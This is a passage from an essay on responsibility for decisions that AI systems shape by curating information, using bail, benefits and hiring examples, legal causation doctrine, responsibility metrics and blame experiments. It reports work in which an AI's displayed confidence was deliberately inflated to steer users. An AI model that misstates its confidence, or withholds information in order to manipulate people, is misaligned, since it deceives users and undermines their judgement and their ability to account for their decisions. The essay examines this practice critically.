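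When the policy withheld help, participants saw the message "assistance is not required." This was sometimes wrong. Under the tighter budget, the 20 emails included about four that the policy left unaided even though participants in an earlier study had done better on them with help. A participant who believed the message would have had less reason to recheck those emails. In court, a missing score could mislead a judge in the same way. The policy might have withheld the score because it would mislead her, or because other cases had used up the budget even though it would help.

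### One hundred bail cases

Both user studies counted every mistake equally, which is reasonable for photographs of chairs and clocks. In bail decisions, the two kinds of mistake harm different people. A wrongful detention jails someone who would have followed the terms of release, while a wrongful release frees someone who breaks them.

Suppose a judge named Ruth decides 100 similar cases, and a designer has good estimates of how well she decides with and without the risk score. The figures are invented.

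| | Wrongful detentions | Wrongful releases | Loss with equal weights | Loss if wrongful releases count double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth alone | 20 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Ruth with the score | 10 | 16 | 26 | 42 |

With equal weights, showing the score reduces the loss from 30 to 26, so the policy shows it. If a wrongful release counts double, showing the score raises the loss from 40 to 42, so the policy withholds it. The algorithm, the defendants and Ruth's habits are the same in both columns. If w is the weight on a wrongful release, showing the score reduces the loss by 10 − 6w per 100 cases, so the policy withholds it when w exceeds about 1.67.

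Suppose the designer chose a weight of two, but Ruth thinks the two mistakes are equally bad. She never sees the score in these cases. Without it, she wrongly detains ten more people per 100 and wrongly releases six fewer, which she would consider a bad exchange. The designer's weights alone determined what she saw.

One of the ten is Omar, who would have come to court as required. Ruth signed the order that keeps him in jail and can explain it from his file, but she doesn't know why she wasn't shown a score, and she may not know that seeing one would have changed her mind. If she thinks a blank space means the score wouldn't be useful, she has no reason to ask for it. She would be more blameworthy if she knew how the policy worked and could request any score with a click, but never did. The designer is at least answerable for choosing a weight that affects who goes to jail.

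The opposite mismatch is possible too. If Ruth counts wrongful releases double and the designer weights both kinds of error equally, she sees the score and makes slightly worse decisions by her own standard. But she at least knows she saw the score, so she can ask how often it leads judges to release the wrong people and give it less weight.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, use the same kind of weighted loss to analyse real bail hearings. In Dane County, Wisconsin, they gave a judge a risk assessment in randomly selected cases, and the judge decided the rest without one. In each case, the judge chose between cash bail and release without a deposit. The researchers point out that whether one prefers decisions made with or without the algorithm's recommendation depends on how serious one considers each kind of mistake relative to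 the other.

Their design also solves a problem that Ruth's designer would face, which is that nobody can count wrongful detentions directly, because nobody finds out what a detained person would have done if released. If the score is shown in randomly chosen cases, the cases with and without it should contain about the same share of people who would comply. If Ruth releases ten more of those people per 100 cases when she has the score, she must be wrongly detaining ten fewer. The researchers can therefore measure the change in each kind of mistake without knowing the total number of wrongful detentions. The formula 10 − 6w uses only those changes. A court would still have to choose w, even if it knew both changes with certainty.

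In Dane County, the judge agreed with the algorithm's recommendation only about 6 percentage points more often after seeing it, and the overall rate of mistakes did not change. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial release and sentencing decisions. Ruth's figures exaggerate a score's likely effect, but even a small change could be worth making or avoiding, depending on w.

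A court can't avoid the choice by showing every score. In Ruth's cases, that would mean accepting six more wrongful releases for ten fewer wrongful detentions, whether or not anyone had considered the tradeoff. The advantage of showing every score is that Ruth can see what may be influencing her.

Another option is to let each judge set w. This resembles Zeiser's proposal that users should be able to customise a tool's values, and it would make the policy serve Ruth's priorities. But judges' priorities differ. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe stricter judges as accepting more needless detentions to avoid releasing people who might offend, and more lenient judges as doing the reverse. With individual settings, the information a judge saw about Omar would depend on which judge was assigned his case, and whether he was released might depend on that too.

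A county could instead set one weight for all its judges. Dane County's system already includes a similar choice, since the formula that turns its risk scores into a recommendation accounts for how much misbehaviour the jurisdiction will tolerate. A judge can read and reject that recommendation, but when the weight is part of a display policy, the judge may see no score and so have nothing to reject.

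### Withholding a score or overstating it

A designer who can predict how people will respond to advice can also change the advice. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, did this in tasks such as identifying the period of a painting. They found that people changed their answer, or their confidence in it, only about half the time after seeing advice, even though the advice was usually better than their own judgement. They fitted a model of this behaviour and used it to calculate what confidence the system should display to get the best final answers.

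The resulting formula never changes which answer the system recommends, but it overstates how sure the system is. With one simple setting, a system that is 55% confident would display 77%. The inflated figures improved people's final answers, at least in tasks where the advice was much better than their own answers. Among new British participants, those who saw the inflated figures were about 5 percentage points more accurate in their final answers than those who saw the unmodified ones. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that the AI "can mislead the user" and say that the method is not suitable for practical use. They also note that the designer chooses the loss function, and that a different one might suit settings where mistakes are very serious.

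*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports a related experiment in which 69 people made forecasts about municipal tasks. In some rounds, they received advice from both an organisation's AI and a personal AI, and the researchers altered the organisation's advice to offset the personal AI's error. The average error of the final forecasts fell but did not disappear, partly because the correction was based on the assumption that people would weight the two recommendations equally and ignore their own first judgement.

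Noti and Chen trained their risk algorithm separately from the policy that decides when to show its scores, partly to avoid this kind of distortion. A single system trained to improve people's final predictions might have learned to give false scores that pushed people in the right direction. Their policy can withhold a score from Ruth, but any score she sees is the algorithm's actual estimate.

Both methods use a prediction of Ruth's behaviour to steer her, and both may improve her decisions on average. If a score is withheld, she can ask for it, provided she knows it exists. But if the screen overstates the algorithm's confidence, she would need the original figure to correct the error, and she has no reason to suspect that a different figure exists. The adjustment could also be wrong for her in particular. If most judges pay too little attention to the algorithm, a designer might display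 77% instead of 55% to compensate, and a judge who takes the number at face value would then rely on it too much.

Overstating the score also damages her ability to answer for the decision more than withholding it does. If she saw no score and Omar's lawyer asks why she detained him, she can give her actual reasons, which may be good. If she relied on an inflated score, she will cite a 77% confidence figure that the algorithm never produced. Her ignorance then excuses her more clearly than it would if the score had been withheld, because someone deliberately gave her a false reason.

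## Whether the designers of a curation policy share the blame

Omar is in jail because Ruth signed an order, and also because a policy kept his risk score off her screen. Suppose Victor leads the team that designed the policy, and chose to count a wrongful release double. His best defence is that Ruth, as the judge, could have released Omar, so jailing him was her decision whatever Victor did beforehand.

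### A later choice that breaks the chain

Lawyers call this kind of defence *novus actus interveniens*, a new act that comes between one person's conduct and the harm. Its best-known modern version is by H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* retells one of Hart and Honoré's examples, in which A throws a lighted cigarette into bracken near a forest. The fire is about to go out when B deliberately pours oil on it, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré say that B caused the forest fire and A did not, whatever A intended.

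Hart and Honoré's general rule is that a second person's "free, deliberate, and informed" intervention normally relieves the first of criminal responsibility. According to *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), a critical study of the English cases, the House of Lords endorsed this rule in *Kennedy (No 2)*, holding that a man who supplied a drug had not caused the death of the adult who chose to inject it. The rule also fits how people ordinarily think. In *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, Summers finds support in experimental psychology for Hart and Honoré's view that people single out free choices and abnormal events as causes. That may help to explain why people so often blame the person who signs a decision, but it doesn't show that they should.

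Ruth's decision was free and deliberate. But Hart and Honoré had in mind a second person who, without acting in concert with the first, exploits a situation the first created. B had his own purpose for the fire, whereas Ruth was using the court's software as Victor intended.

The rule also allows only one of them to be responsible, unless they are accomplices, but courts have not kept to that. *Novus Actus and Beyond* describes a suspect who used a hostage as a shield. A police officer shot at the suspect and killed the hostage. The officer acted voluntarily, and carelessly enough for a civil court to find negligence, yet the suspect remained criminally responsible for the death. So even if Ruth is fully responsible for her order, Victor may be responsible too.

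The weakest part of Victor's defence is the word "informed". In *Field*, an English murder case, the defendant stood to inherit from a man he had secretly drugged for months to make him doubt his sanity. One evening he encouraged the man to drink large amounts of whisky, and the man died. The trial judge told the jury that the victim's choice to drink was informed only if he knew that the defendant meant the drink to kill him. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction and compared the victim to a weak swimmer who goes out to sea because a false friend has promised to rescue him.

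*Novus Actus and Beyond* rejects the comparison. The victim knew he was drinking whisky, and the defendant's motives didn't make it any stronger. The swimmer, however, was wrong about how dangerous the swim was.

The distinction is useful for curated decisions. The caseworker who cut a disability payment after reading a two-page summary was like the swimmer, because the missing letter made the approval much more harmful than it looked. Ruth is better informed. The algorithm calculates Omar's score from facts already in his file, so she has all the evidence and lacks only an analysis of it. If she simply doesn't know that Victor counts wrongful releases double, she is like the whisky drinker, ignorant of someone else's aims. But if she takes the blank space to mean that a score wouldn't have helped her, she is wrong about how far she can trust her own judgement of Omar, and to that extent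 her choice was not informed.

### What a reliance model lets the designer foresee

The philosopher Joel Feinberg thought Hart and Honoré were asking the wrong question. In his view, the more expectable the second person's act is, the less it breaks the causal chain, even if the act is voluntary. *Novus Actus and Beyond* reads him as including two kinds of expectable act: those almost anyone would do in the circumstances, and unusual ones that the first person expects because of special information about the second.

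A reliance model is special information of this kind. Victor can't say he had no idea how judges would use the score, because his policy depends on predicting what they will do with it and without it. The firm that built Susan's hiring software could perhaps say it didn't know how recruiters would use a ranking. Before Ruth opened Omar's file, Victor's software had estimated how often judges wrongly detain such defendants when they don't see a score. His team has a prediction on record for every case, whereas investigators at Three Mile Island had to find an old memo to show that the reactor's supplier knew what operators might do.

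Outside observers also seem to expect more foresight from designers. In an experiment reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants rated an AI system's developer as better able to foresee the harm than its user, and as more to blame. The ratings depended heavily on which version of the story participants read, and they are evidence only of perceived blame.

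Feinberg also asked how hard the first person had to push. If a slight stimulus is enough, the act mostly reflects the character of the person who does it. If even a very resilient person would have given in, the act belongs partly to whoever applied the pressure. This helps Victor, who didn't push Ruth at all. With the score hidden, she did what she would have done if nobody had built the system.

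Victor's conduct therefore looks like an omission, and courts are cautious about blaming people for omissions. In *Broughton*, a man at a festival failed for hours to get effective help for his girlfriend, who was having a bad reaction to a drug he had brought at her request. An expert said she would have had about a 90% chance of surviving with prompt treatment. The Court of Appeal overturned his manslaughter conviction because the expert's estimate left a realistic possibility that she would have died anyway.

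Omar couldn't meet that standard. In the invented figures for Ruth's cases, she wrongly detains 20 people in 100 without the score and 10 with it. In the example, Omar is one of the people the score would have freed, but in a real court nobody would know that. A wrongly detained person could show only that the score would have given him at least an even chance of release. *Novus Actus and Beyond* leaves open whether criminal law should treat the loss of a good chance as enough.

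Moral blame doesn't depend on the answer. A demanding standard of proof protects defendants from prison when there is doubt about what they caused. If the estimates are right, there is no such doubt about the policy as a whole. For every 100 of these cases, ten more people who would have complied go to jail, even if nobody can identify them.

A person is to blame for an omission only if they should have acted. Victor had no duty to invent a risk score, but once the county relied on him to decide when its judges would see one, he had a duty to decide carefully. The company behind the benefits summary can't call its conduct an omission so easily, because its software replaced a file containing the specialist's letter with a two-page summary that didn't include it.

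### Averages, instructions and teams

Someone can knowingly cause harm without knowing whom it will affect. A brewery that knows one in 10,000 of its bottles contains broken glass can't excuse selling them by saying it didn't know who would drink from that bottle. The same applies to Victor if he replies that he foresaw only an average effect and knew nothing about Omar.

The reply does limit what Victor is to blame for. If Ruth reacts to scores in a way few other judges do, he may not have foreseen the resulting mistakes. He should still have checked whether the average fitted her before applying it, at least if the county had enough of her past decisions to show a difference.

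Victor is also not to blame for every wrongful detention that happens while his policy is running. The UK Supreme Court made a similar point in *Hughes*, about a careful driver who had no licence or insurance. Another driver, who was overtired and high on heroin, swerved into his path and died. The court held that the unlicensed man had not caused the death, because there was nothing wrong with how he was driving. In the same way, Ruth would have wrongly detained ten people per 100 even with the score on her screen, so Victor's choice to hide it made no difference to those ten.

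Victor could also reply that the county set the objective and he only carried it out. This is a good defence if the county really made the choice. Suppose he told officials that doubling the weight would mean ten more wrongful detentions and six fewer wrongful releases per 100 of these cases, and they chose it anyway. They have the authority to make that tradeoff and he doesn't. Their decision was also free, deliberate and informed, so Hart and Honoré's rule protects him much better here than it does against Omar's complaint about what Ruth saw.

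Clients are rarely so specific, though. A county is more likely to ask for "fewer mistakes" and leave the engineers to decide what counts as one. If Victor picked the number himself, or reported only that the policy improved decisions, the county was no better informed than Ruth. Some instructions are bad enough that a designer should refuse them, such as an instruction to hide scores only when they favour release.

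Victor may also point out that he was one of many people who worked on the policy. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson observed that when many officials contribute to a decision, it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible. He named this the problem of many hands. The usual responses are to blame whoever is at the top of the hierarchy or the organisation collectively. Thompson thought that both distort the idea of responsibility, and preferred to ask what each person caused and whether they did it willingly.

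Software makes the problem worse. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed many hands as one of four barriers to accountability in computing. The others are treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and letting companies own software without being liable for what it does. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, revisits the list for machine learning.

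None of this shows that nobody is responsible. Braham and van Hees (2009) call that conclusion "too quick" in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*. Suppose an analyst on Victor's team calculated the ten extra detentions and put the figure on slide 40 of a presentation. A product manager removed a button that would have let judges request any score, because it cluttered the screen. A writer composed the message "assistance is not required" for the blank space without asking whether it was true, and an engineer fixed the log-in page.

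The engineer did nothing wrong. The writer was careless about a sentence that might mislead judges. The product manager took away Ruth's easiest way to correct the policy, which is serious if the manager knew what the button was for. The analyst found the problem and reported it, though perhaps too quietly. Victor is to blame for going ahead if he read slide 40. If he had told his staff to stop sending him such slides, he is to blame for not knowing. A company that keeps its emails and meeting notes can usually find out who knew what, though it takes some work.

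### When withholding prevents more mistakes than it causes

Victor's most serious reply is that hiding information can do good. Giacchetta and colleagues tested display policies on past human decisions about fraudulent emails. People were right about 79% of the time without an AI model's help and 76% of the time when they always had it. The best policy for showing the help selectively reached about 81%. If those had been bail decisions, a designer who insisted on always showing the help would have caused more mistakes than one who never showed it.

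But Omar's dispute is partly about which mistakes count towards the total, and how much. If both kinds count equally, hiding the score in Ruth's cases does more harm than good, so Victor can't use the total to defend his policy without also defending how he weights the two kinds.

Even if a designer can defend a curation policy, or the policy reduces the number of mistakes however anyone weighs them, it will probably cause some mistakes that would not have happened otherwise. A traffic engineer might replace a set of lights with a roundabout and see crashes fall from 30 a year to 20, while crashes involving cyclists rise from two to five. Building the roundabout may have been the right decision, but a cyclist injured there can still ask why the improvement had to come partly at cyclists' expense. The engineer can't answer that adequately by pointing to the ten crashes that didn't happen.

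The designer of a curation policy is in the same position. He is answerable for the errors his policy adds, even if it lowers the total. Whether he is also to blame depends on what he could have done instead. The traffic engineer would be to blame if a cheap cycle path would have prevented the extra injuries and nobody considered it. Victor would be to blame if he could have kept most of the benefit while letting Ruth request a score, or if he never checked whether the additional detentions fell mainly on one group of defendants. If he looked for a less harmful policy, found none, told the county about the tradeoff and kept monitoring the results, he may owe Omar an explanation but deserve no blame.

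To give that explanation, he has to know which errors the policy added, and he can't learn that from a net figure. A policy that prevents 200 mistakes and causes 50 has the same net result as one that prevents 150 and causes none, but under the first policy 50 people have a complaint.

### Hiding behind the system, or behind the signer

A designer or deployer can also do wrong after the decision, by attributing it to someone else. Rubel, Castro and Pham's *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* compares this to money laundering, in which criminals mix illegal cash with a legitimate business's earnings to hide its source.

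Their example is a university department chair who has the authority to set the curriculum and wants to abolish the study of phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed was released in burning. To avoid a fight with the phlogiston scholars, the chair appoints a committee of people who are known to want the same thing. When the scholars complain, the chair says it was the committee's decision. On Rubel and colleagues' definition, a person or organisation launders its agency if:

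1. It is morally responsible for some area of activity, such as the curriculum.
2. It gives another person, process or system a causal role in that area.
3. It implies that this other party has morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability.
4. It thereby obscures how much it caused itself.
5. As a result, it fails to account properly for what happens.

The last condition separates laundering from ordinary delegation. Another chair might also expect a committee to abolish phlogiston studies, but appoint one because they really want colleagues to decide. That chair only has to explain why they appointed a committee, while the first chair owes the scholars an explanation for the abolition itself and has made it hard for them to ask for one.

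Rubel and colleagues find the same difference between two of Uber's practices. Uber's app reminded drivers how close they were to their own earnings goals, and the company openly described these reminders as an incentive to keep driving. The app also told drivers when Uber expected high demand to raise fares. Drivers who responded increased the supply of cars, and the higher fares sometimes disappeared before they could earn them. Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, said, "We are not setting the price. The market is setting the price." Rubel and colleagues consider only the fare predictions to be laundering, because Uber had designed the system that led drivers to expect higher fares and then contributed to the loss of those fares.

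In most of their cases people hide behind software, but in a curated decision the designer and the deployer can hide behind the signer. The definition allows for this, since the chair hid behind people too. If ProPublica's account of Cigna is right, the company meets all five conditions. It was responsible for deciding which claims to pay, and it gave its doctors a role in denying them. The signed letters implied that a doctor had used medical judgement, which drew attention away from the list that had determined the result. A patient who asked why a blood test was not "medically necessary" then got no honest answer. The letters kept patients from asking about the list even if nobody ever blamed a doctor, so this kind of hiding doesn't require a moral crumple zone.

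Victor would launder his agency if he told Omar's lawyer that the software only supports judges and that Ruth had the final say. Both statements are true, but together they suggest that the software had nothing to do with the detention. Misleading the lawyer would be wrong even if Victor's policy was the best one available. Rubel and colleagues add that a company can launder its agency by claiming a responsibility gap, for instance by saying that machine learning is too opaque for anyone to have foreseen an injury. The claim may sometimes be true, but companies have an obvious interest in making it.

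A court can guard against laundering by requiring whoever signs a decision to give reasons for it. In Wisconsin, a judge who had seen Eric Loomis's risk score from COMPAS, a commercial tool, gave him a sentence near the top of the range. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence because the judge had cited factors independent of the score that supported it. The court also barred judges from using such scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Rubel and colleagues conclude that the ruling keeps responsibility with the sentencing court.

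That seems a little generous. They admit that the judge might have formed his view from the score and found the other reasons afterwards. A rule about stated reasons also doesn't help when the tool influences a decision by leaving something out. Ruth could give excellent independent reasons for detaining Omar, and nothing in them would show the influence of Victor's policy.

### Measuring the signer's share

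Some researchers have tried to put numbers on all this. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure how much of a decision comes from the human and not from the machine:

Human share = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Z is the decision, Y is the system's output, and H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. H(Z) is an observer's uncertainty about the decision before they know anything about the case, and H(Z|Y) is their remaining uncertainty after they see the output. The signer's share is zero if the observer can predict the decision exactly from the output, and one if the output doesn't reduce their uncertainty at all.

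Suppose a system recommends cutting payments in half of all cases and keeping them in the other half, and a caseworker follows each recommendation 95% of the time. Without seeing the recommendation, an observer might as well toss a coin, so H(Z) is 1 bit. After seeing it, the remaining uncertainty is:

H(Z|Y) = −0.95 × log₂(0.95) − 0.05 × log₂(0.05) ≈ 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29

The caseworker's share is therefore about 0.29. It falls quickly as people follow the system more often.

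| How often the signer follows the system | Signer's share |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.72 |
| 95% | 0.29 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0.00 |

Douer and Meyer applied the formula to a simplified weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, with a human who makes the final decision. They assumed the human was rational and knew how good the system was. If the system was more than twice as good as the human at telling the two apart, the human's share fell below 20%. It made no difference whether the human had to approve each attack or only had the power to stop it.

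Disagreement about values increased the human's share of responsibility. When the system was three times as good as the human and both weighed mistakes similarly, that share was under 10%. When the two used very different thresholds for calling something a target, it rose to between 40% and 50%, because the human had reason to trust the system less.

Douer and Meyer want designers to use the formula before building a system, to find out whether its human operator would have any real influence. They warn that putting someone who contributes very little formally in charge can expose them to unfair legal liability and self-blame. This is a sensible use of the formula, which measures average causal influence over many future cases. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), Douer and Meyer later added measures for a single past event.

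The measure gives some odd results as a guide to blame. A caseworker who ignores the system and tosses a coin gets a share of one, while a caseworker who always does the opposite of what it recommends gets zero. One who reads every file and agrees with 95% of the recommendations gets the same share, 0.29, as one who approves 95% of them without reading anything. The other 0.71 includes the influence of the facts the system reports, which would have affected any competent decision, so it isn't the designer's share of the blame either.

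The formula also fails for withheld information. In the 100 cases where Victor's policy hides the score, the system always outputs the same blank space, so an observer can't predict anything from it. H(Z|Y) then equals H(Z), and the formula makes Ruth wholly responsible, with a share of one, even though hiding the score in these cases sends ten more people to jail.

### Measuring responsibility for one outcome

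Chockler and Halpern instead start with a particular harm and ask how close each person's act came to making the difference. An act's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that act alone. If a candidate wins a vote by 6 to 5, each supporter could have changed the result, so k is 0 and each supporter's degree is 1. If the candidate wins by 11 to 0, five other people would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each supporter's degree is 1/6.

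The disability payment would not have been wrongly cut if the summary had included the letter or if the caseworker had refused to sign. k is therefore zero for both the omission and the signature, so the company and the caseworker each have a degree of responsibility of one. The agency also has a degree of one if a lower quota would have led the caseworker to open the file. The three degrees can add up to three because they aren't shares of a fixed amount, so showing that the caseworker was fully responsible doesn't reduce the company's responsibility.

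A measure of responsibility can compare people with one another. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the people who produced it. If the omission and the signature were the only factors, this method would assign half the responsibility to each, because both were equally necessary for the harm. This might help to divide a bill, but it doesn't account for what either party knew.

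Chockler and Halpern account for what a person knew with a separate measure, the degree of blame. It is the degree of responsibility the person should have expected before acting, averaged over the situations they thought possible. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, knowing that only one rifle is loaded but not which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of one, and the others have zero. If they all think each rifle is equally likely to be loaded, all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

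Suppose the software company's tests show that one in ten of the cuts approved from its summaries is wrong because a letter is missing. A caseworker who has had no warning might guess one in a hundred. When a cut is wrong for this reason, both have a degree of responsibility of one. For any given cut, though, the company's degree of blame is 0.10 and the caseworker's is 0.01.

A company could keep its degree of blame low by never running the tests. Chockler and Halpern answer that a court may use what someone should have believed instead of what they did believe. In their example, a doctor's degree of blame for a fatal prescription is zero given his own beliefs, but high given what he would have learned from the medical literature and a blood-pressure test. The formula works with either set of beliefs, so it can't settle which to use. That choice depends on the same argument about culpable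 ignorance that arose over Cigna's doctors. With a company, someone must also decide whose beliefs count as the company's.

The degree of responsibility also has a loophole, because a designer could halve its own degree by having another firm install a second bad filter. If each filter would have removed the letter on its own, one other thing has to change before either filter makes a difference, so each has a degree of only 1/2. Chockler and Halpern note that under American tort law, a wrongdoer's responsibility generally does not shrink when somebody else also caused the injury.

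They also say they deliberately left out a person's intentions and alternatives, both of which matter morally, and Douer and Meyer's formula omits them too. Suppose two designers each build Victor's policy for a different county, with the same forecast of ten extra wrongful detentions per 100 cases. One argued for a lower weight, lost, and made sure the forecast was on the first page of the judges' manual. The other kept it out of the manual because the company might have lost the contract over it. If the judges in both counties behave identically, the calculations give the same results for both designers.

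## Experiments on who gets blamed: drone overseers, court reviewers and physicians

Researchers can test Elish's idea that people blame the human closest to a machine by giving hundreds of people versions of a story that differ in some details and asking who was responsible. They can also put someone in charge of a simulated system and ask how responsible that person feels when it fails.

These experiments measure felt responsibility (people's ratings of themselves) or perceived responsibility (their ratings of others). Both can be mistaken. For example, a careful driver who hits a child running out from between parked cars may feel guilty for years, and a manager who ignored three warnings may feel no guilt. The results are still useful because lay jurors decide some lawsuits, and because people who don't feel responsible for a decision may take less care over it.

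### Drone overseers and a crash nobody could prevent

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone. Each watched ten 40-second flights in which something went wrong, such as bad weather or a broken camera. They then had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. One group could choose any of the six. For the others, an AI system greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one.

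In the first nine flights, the system never removed the correct action. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one failure. Participants then rated their agreement with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

Participants with one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, who did not differ significantly from one another. Ratings of the system's developer did not differ between the groups. The paper is inconsistent about ratings of the AI system itself. The abstract reports no change, but the results include a significant difference between the groups with one and six actions.

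The people with six actions felt more responsible for the last crash than the people with one, although nobody could have prevented it. That is understandable, because choosing well had saved the drone on earlier flights and they couldn't have known that this flight was different. But it means their feelings depended on having a choice, even when none of the options would have helped.

The result for two actions matters most for curated decisions. If a benefits system cut a caseworker's options from four to two, the caseworker might feel just as responsible as before. The drone overseers could see the greyed-out actions and knew the system had restricted their choices. A caseworker who never sees the option "order a new examination" has even less reason to feel that someone else shaped the decision.

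People also made more accurate decisions when they were restricted to one action, but not when they were left with two or four. Faas and colleagues worry that designers will respond by adding a "pseudo-choice", an option that does nothing except make the overseer look responsible. The button for rejecting every action was probably a pseudo-choice, since rejection couldn't save the drone, and participants used it in fewer than 2% of decisions. The caseworker whose refusals go to a colleague who always approves also has a pseudo-choice.

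### A court reviewer and three amounts of AI

In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* (Liu and Li, 2026), 300 adults each read one of three accounts of a legal decision that had given too little weight to mitigating facts. They then rated the responsibility of the human reviewer and of the AI system from 1 to 7.

| What the AI did | What the reviewer did | Reviewer's rating | AI's rating |
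|---|---|---|---|
| Searched for and organised documents | Assessed the evidence independently and made the recommendation | 5.56 | 1.99 |
| Recommended an outcome and gave reasons | Could inspect the evidence and revise or reject the recommendation | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| Did most of the analysis | Mainly checked for obvious procedural errors, then confirmed | 3.87 | 4.76 |

Readers held the reviewer most responsible when the AI only searched for and organised documents. This version is closest to the benefits summary, whose software also made no recommendations. The result may suggest, but does not show, that people overlook the power of whoever selects the facts.

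The experiment can't support that conclusion, because three things changed together: what the AI did, how much authority the reviewer had, and how easily the reviewer could intervene. In the first version the reviewer assessed the evidence independently, which is a good reason to hold that person responsible whatever software found the documents. Readers were also told that the decision had underweighted the mitigating facts, not that the search had missed them. This naturally suggests that the reviewer saw the facts and gave them too little weight. The benefits caseworker, by contrast, never saw the letter. Liu and Li say a new experiment is needed to find out how people judge a reviewer whose AI lacked crucial information.

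The researchers also averaged participants' answers about legal responsibility, accountability, blame and the duty to prevent mistakes into one score. Someone might think that the benefits caseworker had a duty to check the file but doesn't deserve blame for a letter that nobody mentioned, and a single score hides that distinction. The participants were all between 18 and 35 and came from one city, and it is unclear from the surviving records why 18 of the original 318 candidates dropped out of the sample.

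### When the partner is an AI

A set of experiments on bank loans seems to contradict Liu and Li. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four studies with about 1,800 participants in total. In the story, a team of either two people or one person and an AI had made a mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants, and nothing showed which member had caused it.

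In every study, participants held the human more responsible when the partner was an AI, by 7 to 14 points on a 100-point scale. This happened even when they imagined themselves as the human. In one study of discrimination, they gave themselves 56 points when they imagined working with an AI and 45 when they imagined working with a colleague. Nyilasy and colleagues found that people saw the AI as less autonomous and that this helped to explain the difference, but beliefs about whether the AI had a mind did not.

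The two sets of results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Liu and Li compared an AI that does a lot with one that does a little, while Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI with a person. A human may seem less responsible as the AI takes over more of the work, but still seem more responsible than someone who shared the same work with a colleague.

If the loan results carry over to summaries, people would blame the benefits caseworker more when software had left out the letter than when a junior colleague had. It's hard to see why they should, since the caseworker knows the same amount and has the same ten minutes in both cases. One possible defence is that people expect users to be more suspicious of software, but a colleague who reduces 300 pages to two will also leave things out.

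People may also say that someone is more responsible without being willing to punish them for it. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) tested this with real money. Sixty people chose between keeping 100 points for themselves and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a carbon-offset charity. Some first read advice from GPT-4 or a person recommending one of the options. A separate group of 633 Americans then judged such choices. Each could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishing a decision-maker, who lost three points for every one spent.

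When nobody had given advice, the evaluators spent an average of 5.4 points punishing the selfish choice. They spent 4.3 when the advice had encouraged selfishness and 6.1 when the decision-maker had ignored advice to share. Whether the advice came from an AI or a person made no significant difference. After selfish advice, the evaluators spent an average of 4.33 points when the adviser was an AI and 4.35 when it was a person.

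The same evaluators did distinguish between human and AI advisers when asked to divide responsibility between decision-maker and adviser. When the decision-maker had followed selfish advice, they assigned 38 points out of 100 to a human adviser and 36 to an AI. The difference is in the same direction as in the loan studies, but it is tiny. Leib and colleagues suggest that it may have been too small to change what people would pay to punish.

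Following bad advice therefore reduced the punishment by about a fifth. But these decision-makers knew they were keeping the charity's money, and the advice only encouraged them. A signer whose summary omits the decisive fact has a much better excuse, so this reduction is a poor guide to how much people would forgive the signer.

### Blame for the nurse, the designers and the board

Most of these experiments leave out the designer or the deployer. *In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference abstract, includes both. In its two experiments, a total of 780 participants read about a hospital whose AI triage tool wrongly gave low priority to a patient, who died. They rated the responsibility of the AI, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the board that commissioned it.

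The first experiment compared a nurse who had to authorise every decision with one who stepped in only when necessary. Participants rated the two about the same, and ratings changed a great deal only when the tool ran without human oversight. Approving each decision and being able to stop it are likewise equivalent in Douer and Meyer's formula. Regulators and scholars pay much more attention to this distinction than the participants did.

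In the second experiment, some participants read about a tool that met Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking and tracing conditions, and others read about one that did not. The second group held the IT staff and the board more responsible, but did not hold the nurse less responsible.

People evidently don't treat responsibility as a fixed amount to share out, and here they agree with Chockler and Halpern. But if a tool responds to the wrong reasons and nobody adequately understands it, the nurse is probably in a worse position to know that its answer is wrong. Under the knowledge condition, that would be a reason to blame the nurse less. The unchanged rating is therefore some of the better experimental evidence for a moral crumple zone. It isn't conclusive, because a nurse can also look at the patient, and one who ignored obvious symptoms would be to blame however badly the IT staff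 had designed the tool.

### Who inherits the machine's share of the blame

In Liu and Li's third version, readers held the AI more responsible than the reviewer. An AI system can't pay compensation, so a real court that considers it partly at fault still has to assign that fault to somebody else.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, recruited 199 Americans as mock jurors to judge accidents involving generative AI, such as the leak of a confidential manuscript or the deletion of a business's data. Each juror judged two of four accidents, dividing the fault by percentage among the victim, the person using the AI, the company that deployed it and the AI itself. The researchers then told the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

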